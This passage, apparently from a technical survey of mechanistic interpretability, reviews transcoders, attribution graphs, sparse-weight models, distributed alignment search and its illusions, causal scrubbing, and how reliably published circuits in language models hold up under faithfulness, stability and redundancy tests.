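SAE features describe what an activation contains, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another. A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate the MLP layer itself, by predicting its output from its input through sparsely active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. They then built a diagram for each prompt, called an attribution graph:

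1. Compute the features. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are $a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$, where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the prediction $\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$. The result is the full replacement model.
3. Make a local replacement model for the prompt. This means adding each prediction error back as a constant, and freezing the attention fractions and normalisation factors at their values in the original run.
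4. Compute the edges. Everything between two features is now linear, so an edge's strength is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Prune nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The best full replacement model of the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. The local version always gives the original output, but only because the added errors restore the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues test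 their graphs by changing features in the original model.

One such test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit pathway, features that respond to a 6 and a 9 activated features for sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the size pathway was largely unaffected and the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model output 91.

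Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, using both cross-layer transcoders and simpler transcoders trained separately for each layer.

### What attribution graphs leave out

When attention is frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction and omits the step in which an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the prompt but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

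Researchers can attribute attention scores to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach has made progress, but that the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple, because the computation is spread across many heads.

Features can also be too specific, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features were also less general in larger transcoders. Splitting can leave gaps in general features. For example, a feature for US cities may not activate on New York and Los Angeles if more specific features cover them. Smaller transcoders reduce splitting but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead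 grouped related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Other researchers have proposed autoencoders that learn general and specific features together.

A more serious objection is that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output through different steps from the model's. Suppose a model uses A to compute B, and B to compute C, in successive layers. A cross-layer feature that detects A can write both B and C directly. The outputs match on normal runs, but suppressing B would remove C in the original model and not in the replacement model built from transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders trained layer by layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer version attributed the Copenhagen features' whole contribution to the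 first layer. The cross-layer graph was easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 instead of 3.7, but it left out the interaction.

Ameisen and colleagues reply that researchers can check for such differences. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for individual steps that researchers have tested than for long chains of untested ones.

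### Plain neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they need no training, leave no reconstruction error, and cannot replace the model's own computation with a different one. Ameisen and colleagues say that their method still produces useful insights with MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. Their findings on addition support this, because an earlier study of neurons had identified similar heuristics based on last digits and approximate size.

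On their general measures, however, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons. The researchers selected neurons fairly crudely, by setting every activation below a chosen threshold to zero, so a better method might narrow the gap. Neurons seem to be sufficient for some behaviours, but this evidence does not show that they are as good as learned features in general.

### Training models with sparse weights

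Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers whose own neurons are easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned which nodes they could replace with their average activations while keeping the loss at a target level. Nodes here are very small units, such as single neurons or channels of an attention head, and an edge is one nonzero weight. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar training loss. Ablating only the nodes in these circuits severely damaged performance, so the circuits were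 necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the end of the string.

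Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this circuit to predict that long nested lists would cause errors by diluting the average. The whole model did fail on such lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good ablation score, because it led the researchers to an error that nobody had looked for.

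The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match frontier models. Circuits for harder tasks still contain nodes with several roles. *Weight-sparse transformers* therefore makes a first attempt to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote after a double-quoted string. The effect was weaker in a second test, on choosing between a colon and a new line.

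*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights had understandable roles, far more than in dense models. Parameter decomposition, covered in later sections, works on the weights of ordinary models instead.

### Subspaces that match a hypothesis

A researcher who already has an algorithm in mind can search for where a network stores the algorithm's variables. The basic test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the result. The researcher runs the network on a base input but sets some part of the network to the value that part has on a source input, then does the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm. If the network implements the algorithm, the two outputs should agree.

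Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the algorithm's first variable with its value from the source changes "false and true" to "true and true", so the answer should become true.

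| Value taken from the source | Network's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | −0.26 | False |
| First coordinate after rotating back by 20 degrees | 0.08 | True |

The network stores both variables, but neither neuron holds just one of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for a rotation that maximises interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree.

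Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. They hypothesised that the network first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal. DAS found subspaces for these two checks with 100% accuracy, while the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search reached 60%. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, DAS also found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog entails mammal". But this subspace could be split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so the model may only have stored both words there without yet comparing them. A high score can therefore support a wrong hypothesis about what a subspace represents.

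DAS originally required researchers to try different subspace sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the size along with the rotation.

### Subspace patches that activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model does not normally use that subspace. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first does not affect the output, and the second could but is always 0.

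Patching from $x=1$ into $x=0$ along the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise equally changes the hidden units from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output from 0 to 1. A researcher would expect this result from patching the unit that carries $x$, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. Instead, the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs changes $h_2$ through the patched direction, which activates a dormant pathway.

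MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal that determines which of the two names the name movers avoid in the name-completion task. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the task according to the original circuit study, and measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference.

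| Patch in the layer 8 MLP | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All neurons | −8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% |

The direction appears to carry almost half the signal, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly helps the model. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. By contrast, DAS found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream. Further experiments supported this second direction's role in the circuit.

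Makelov and colleagues also proved that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. Edits like ROME's can therefore insert a fact by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why editing worked in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact.

This may not always be an illusion. The small network is equivalent to one with rotated hidden units, in which the suspicious direction carries $x$. In a real model, one could also say that the MLP contains two genuine signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find it implausible, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would need to contain such a pair. In either case, researchers can guard against the problem by also patching the whole component and removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore.

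Chen, Zhang and Feng (*Latent Assembly*, 2026) directly tested whether a model uses a state that researchers have found. They built transformers with identical behaviour from known programs. In one version, later layers read a particular state, and in the other they read a duplicate of it. Intervening on the state produced the intended change in 64 of 64 cases in the first version and 0 of 64 in the second, so the test can detect an unused copy. A dormant pathway is harder to detect because patching it does change the output.

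### Alignment maps that are too flexible

DAS uses rotations, so it can find only variables that the network stores in linear subspaces. Some features do not fit this pattern neatly. Mueller and colleagues give the example of models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Causal abstraction, the general theory of when an algorithm describes a network, also permits non-linear maps between the two.

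Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if there are no restrictions on the map between hidden states and the algorithm's variables. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the hidden state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Another is that the hidden states can produce every possible output, so after an intervention the map can produce a hidden state that gives the answer the algorithm requires. Such a match is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because the map can do the algorithm's computation.

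Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name-completion task, even though those models cannot do the task. The maps also succeeded on the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do it either.

Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the proof, but it also assumes that the network represents information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even linear maps can exploit chance structure. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise accuracy on random networks when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, but not when the networks were small. However, Sutter and colleagues found that models needed less complex maps for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity required may be informative. A researcher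 can therefore fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights, and largely discount a match that the copy also achieves.

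## Testing a proposed circuit

A search algorithm returns a circuit even when the model has no compact mechanism for the behaviour, so researchers need tests that a bad circuit would fail.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the name-completion circuit when they published it. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when the researcher ablates everything outside $C$. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit that remains when the researcher also ablates a set of heads $K$.

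| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in $C$ |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ in $C$, there is a set $K$ of other heads in $C$ for which $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large |

Suppose a model has two separate pathways, either of which is enough to produce the right answer, and each pathway fails if any of its units is missing. A circuit containing only the first pathway is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because if the researcher ablates that pathway in both the model and the circuit, the model still answers correctly through the second pathway while the circuit has no units left. A circuit containing both pathways is complete. It is also minimal under this definition, even though removing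 any single unit does not change its answer, because the definition lets the researcher ablate one pathway first, after which every unit in the other is necessary.

The name-completion circuit was fairly faithful. Its logit difference differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46. Completeness was harder to check, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gaps were small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads, such as all the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached as much as 3.09.

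They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers. Random sets $K$ were enough to show that it was incomplete. It explained less than the full circuit, but a comparison on faithfulness alone would have favored it because its faithfulness gap was smaller, at only about 0.1.

### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which parts of the network matter, but not claims about what those parts do, such as that a certain head detects repeated names. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test for such claims. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple graph of the computation and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each node.

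The hypothesis then implies that two kinds of swap should be harmless. The researcher can replace a part's activation with its activation on any other input for which the corresponding node in the simple graph has the same value. Anything unimportant under the hypothesis can take its activation from a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once, working backwards from the output.

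In Redwood's example, a model receives three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second and unit D combines the results, while unit C and the third number don't matter. Starting from the input (5, 6, 7), whose answer is "true", one round might go like this:

1. Choose another input whose answer is "true", such as (8, 0, 4), to determine what D should receive.
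2. For A, choose an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 9, 1). Compute A from the 4, taking the other two numbers from a random input.
3. For B, choose an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is greater than 3, such as (7, 2, 5). Compute B from the 2, again with random values for the rest.
4. Compute C on a random input.
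5. Compute D from these values and check whether the output is still "true".

If A really checked whether the first number was greater than 5, the 4 would make the answer wrong. The loss in performance over many rounds shows how inaccurate the hypothesis is.

Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. Two partly detailed versions scored 88% and 84%, and the fully detailed version scored 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it can fail in more ways.

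The standard account of induction heads did much worse, recovering only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to allow the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to receive information by several more routes.

A hypothesis can score well and still be wrong or incomplete. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis can also score too well because it omits parts that lower performance, such as the negative name movers. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most.

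Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that the results had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. Few others had adopted the method, partly, he thought, because it makes explanations look bad. A reply in the same discussion mentions toy models, including one for modular arithmetic, whose explanations held up well.

### How scores depend on the method of ablation

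All of these tests require the researcher to ablate something. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define such a test. Some, such as the replacement value and the direction, arise in any patching experiment. Others include whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, and whether to patch the circuit or everything else. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

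They then rescored the name-completion circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Replacing activations with those from single prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating every token position. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specified token positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

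A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first. The middle half of the scores on individual prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while reproducing its behaviour on few individual prompts.

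Miller and colleagues explain why ACDC, the algorithm that removes edges one at a time, had seemed to fail on transformers built to run known programs. One such program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The transformer running it has an edge that carries information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting this edge to zero destroys the information, but patching in its value from another prompt changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had searched with patches from other prompts but counted the edge as part of the true circuit. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the type of ablation, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly.

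They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. In the name-completion task, zeroing activations tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences leaves that decision in place, so it tests only the choice between names.

### Formal hypothesis tests

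Also in 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from transformers built to run known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Two came from small trained transformers, one for induction and one for completing Python documentation. The other two were GPT-2 Small's circuits for name completion and for choosing a later year.

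| Test | What the circuit has to do | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on roughly half the prompts (40% to 60%) | Both built-in circuits |
| Independence | Leave nothing behind, when removed, whose score is statistically related to the full model's | Both built-in circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Contain only edges that matter more than 90% of randomly added ones | Both built-in circuits, induction, Python documentation |

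Neither GPT-2 circuit passed any of the three tests. A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it performs almost as well as the model, because the test counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores by how much. Passing a test is only weak evidence that a circuit is ideal. Each test starts from the assumption that it is, which is rejected only if there is enough evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

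The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about half the edges in the year circuit, or a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that each head in their circuit contributed at least 1% of the logit difference. They tested heads rather than edges, and often removed related heads first so that each remaining one mattered more.

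Shi and colleagues also found that both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But patching corrupted activations into either circuit did more damage than patching them into the entire model. A large drop in performance after ablation is therefore poor evidence by itself that researchers have found the right parts.

### Repeating the search on different data

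The 2024 studies tested circuits as published. Later work examined whether repeating the search would produce the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treated a circuit as an estimate that is computed from a sample of prompts and should come with a measure of uncertainty.

One study used gradient-based methods from the EAP family on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were name completion, verb agreement and choosing a later year. For each task, the study bootstrapped 100 new datasets, drawing prompts from the original with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit search on each dataset. It also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrases of the old ones.

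The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Source of variation | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the generator | 0.790 | 30% |
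| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

With a Jaccard index of 0.561, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, while individual edges are sensitive to sampling noise. A bootstrap dataset also repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The paraphrase row omits verb agreement because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

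Even with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. These differences between prompts are not necessarily errors, since an edge may matter more on some prompts than on others, and averaging over many prompts reduces the problem. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves the average accurate to about 5%. Errors of that size can still change whether an edge near the cutoff is included in the circuit.

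Changing the search settings had larger effects. In the instruction-trained Llama, six of seven configurations gave circuits for the year task with errors of 19% or 20%, but these circuits had 10 to 28 edges, and one had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit. The circuits for name completion had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are little evidence of how much good circuits vary.

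Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report:

- the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets;
- the settings they used and, ideally, how other settings would change the circuit;
- how the circuit changes with the corruption, for example as the amount of noise increases.

One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its Jaccard index is at least 0.8. The index counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core might miss this threshold only because its minor edges vary. The experiments behind the proposal covered just one family of methods, although any method that averages scores over a sample and applies a cutoff could have similar problems.

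### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data would reduce sampling noise, but it would not single out one circuit if several fitted the behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple circuits of this kind in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

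Of all the possible circuits in this network, 85 computed the function perfectly when run on their own. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with its activations. Interpretations can differ because the same function can be built as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which require different intermediate steps.

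Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. The researchers tried two algorithms for the function, and both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions. In total, there were 159 different ways to map the two algorithms onto the network.

These counts probably overstate the number of real alternatives. The 85 circuits did not have to be minimal, so some may differ only by an edge that does nothing. The task is also so simple that it does little to distinguish between explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates.

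As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only the last few layers. They note that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is only to predict or control a model. For understanding how the model works, they suggest stricter criteria, including a causal justification for whatever the explanation leaves out.

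A small study, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026), tried something similar by testing the rest of the network as well as the circuit. It patches each of them in both directions, which gives four scores:

| Part patched | Clean values into a corrupted run | Corrupted values into a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Sufficiency: the clean output returns | Necessity: the clean output disappears |
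| Everything else | Completeness: the clean output does not return | Independence: the clean output survives |

"Completeness" and "independence" mean something different here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues. Several candidates in a toy network had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Testing their surroundings narrowed the choice to one set of nodes, which scored highest on both completeness and independence. But several ways of connecting those nodes still tied on every score, and some of these circuits were not contained in one another. The study used only one toy network, with four inputs, so it cannot show how often such ties occur. It suggests examining the weights next, since methods that work on activations may be unable to distinguish the tied circuits.

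### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits with different edges might describe different mechanisms or different parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* investigated this with a copying task. The model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C" again, and has to produce "D". The prompts came in five conditions, four using tokens from a single frequency band, from rare to common, and one using a mixture. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

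Repeating the ACDC search within one frequency band changed the circuit nearly as much as switching bands did, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Of the edges unique to one band, only 1% to 2% appeared in all three runs. This weakens the evidence that the circuits were specialised, which was that only 15% of the edges ACDC ever selected in the largest model appeared under all five conditions.

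More importantly, the researchers tested whether these edges helped their own band more than others. When they added the edges to those shared by all conditions, accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the edges' own band. In the four larger models, edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also suggested that the model represented the information the same way across bands.

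The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found using rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found using common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. This difference may not require a second mechanism, because the rarer-token circuits were slightly larger and contained a larger share of the common-token circuits' edges than vice versa.

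A control experiment showed that the tests could detect different mechanisms. Small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different parts, the circuits differed in both structure and function. The main experiment therefore shows that different edge lists are not enough to infer different mechanisms. Whether circuits for one task always share a mechanism remains unestablished, especially since copying a rare token requires the same steps as copying a common one.

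This result and the exhaustive search of small networks use different criteria for whether two circuits count as the same explanation. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats circuits as equivalent if they work on each other's prompts and the model's representations are interchangeable. A researcher who wants to know which computation the model performs can accept several such circuits, but removing the behaviour by editing particular edges requires knowing about all of them.

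The study also found that a common shortcut hides these differences. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of each unit in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

If several circuits can pass the same test, passing it cannot show that one of them is the model's mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, base a general argument on this point. Papers often cite a high score on a metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim. The score measures what happened after an intervention, but the claim requires further assumptions. Activation patching requires assuming that the circuit includes every causal route, that the patch did not activate a dormant route, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

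They therefore want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions and say how the researchers tested each important one or what finding would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The central point is sound, as the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described illustrate, but the argument applies to some causal claims more than others. In statistics, identification means recovering an effect from data that do not show it directly. A researcher with full access to a network can measure the effect of a patch directly, so the claim that patching a head lowers the logit difference by 2 needs few assumptions beyond correct code. The claim that the model uses this head to choose the name, however, needs the assumptions that Lin and Liu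 list.

Researchers can also test some of these assumptions. In the name-completion paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported the sets of heads for which it was not, although Lin and Liu present the paper as an example of unstated assumptions.

The evidence that most papers neglect their assumptions is weak. One person coded ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Five of the papers used a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three partly did so. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one. The two coders agreed only slightly better than chance on whether papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is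 perfect agreement).

Lin and Liu say that their position rests on the logic of causal claims, not on these counts, and the logic does support it. They answer the objection that such sections would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should look for specific assumptions and possible refutations. The most useful requirement seems to be saying what would count against a claim, because that is harder to do with a standard paragraph.

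### A checklist for published circuits

1. Does the paper specify the prompts, units, type of ablation and metric well enough for someone else to repeat the test?
2. When the researchers tested the circuit, did they keep only the edges and positions it lists?
3. Does the circuit match the model on most individual prompts, or only on average?
4. Does it still match after the researchers ablate the same heads in both, including heads chosen to make the two disagree?
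5. Does it beat random circuits of the same size or larger, and could it do as well with fewer edges?
6. How many of its edges reappear with resampled prompts and other reasonable settings?
7. If the paper says what a part does, did the researchers test this by swapping activations that should be equivalent, or by predicting behaviour on new inputs?
8. If it says that two circuits are different mechanisms, did they try each circuit on the other's prompts?
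9. What result would have made the researchers give up the claim?

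## Redundant and interacting parts

A circuit can fail a completeness test because the search missed some of its parts. This is especially likely when parts are redundant or work only in combination, since most search methods begin by changing one unit at a time.

### Either unit or both

Suppose two units have activations $a$ and $b$, both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. One network outputs the larger activation, and another outputs the smaller.

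| Run | $y=\max(a,b)$ | $y=\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with either unit removed | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with either unit added | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with both added | 1 | 1 |

When a network takes the maximum of two units, removing either unit from the clean run changes nothing, but adding either to the corrupted run gives the full effect. When it takes the minimum, removing either unit eliminates the effect, and adding either changes nothing. Testing in only one direction therefore misses both units in one of the networks. These networks are numerical versions of the OR and AND gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to compare noising with denoising.

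*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs sum, so either kind of test finds them all. Most search methods remove units from the clean run, so they have trouble with OR gates. Methods that score every edge from a single gradient miss both inputs to an OR gate. ACDC permanently removes each edge it rejects, so it discards one input and then has to keep the other. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse, because one input per OR gate is enough to reproduce the output, and the smallest faithful circuit therefore contains no backups.

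To remedy this, they search in both directions and compare the results. Edges found only by removal belong to AND gates, edges found only by addition belong to OR gates, and edges found both ways belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need equally strict cutoffs, or some ADDER edges will get the wrong label. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for one function.

### The Hydra effect

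The backup heads in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit were an early sign that language models contain such redundancy. *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind, looked for it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the last token, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts.

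"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information and so should lower the logit by at least as much as the direct effect.

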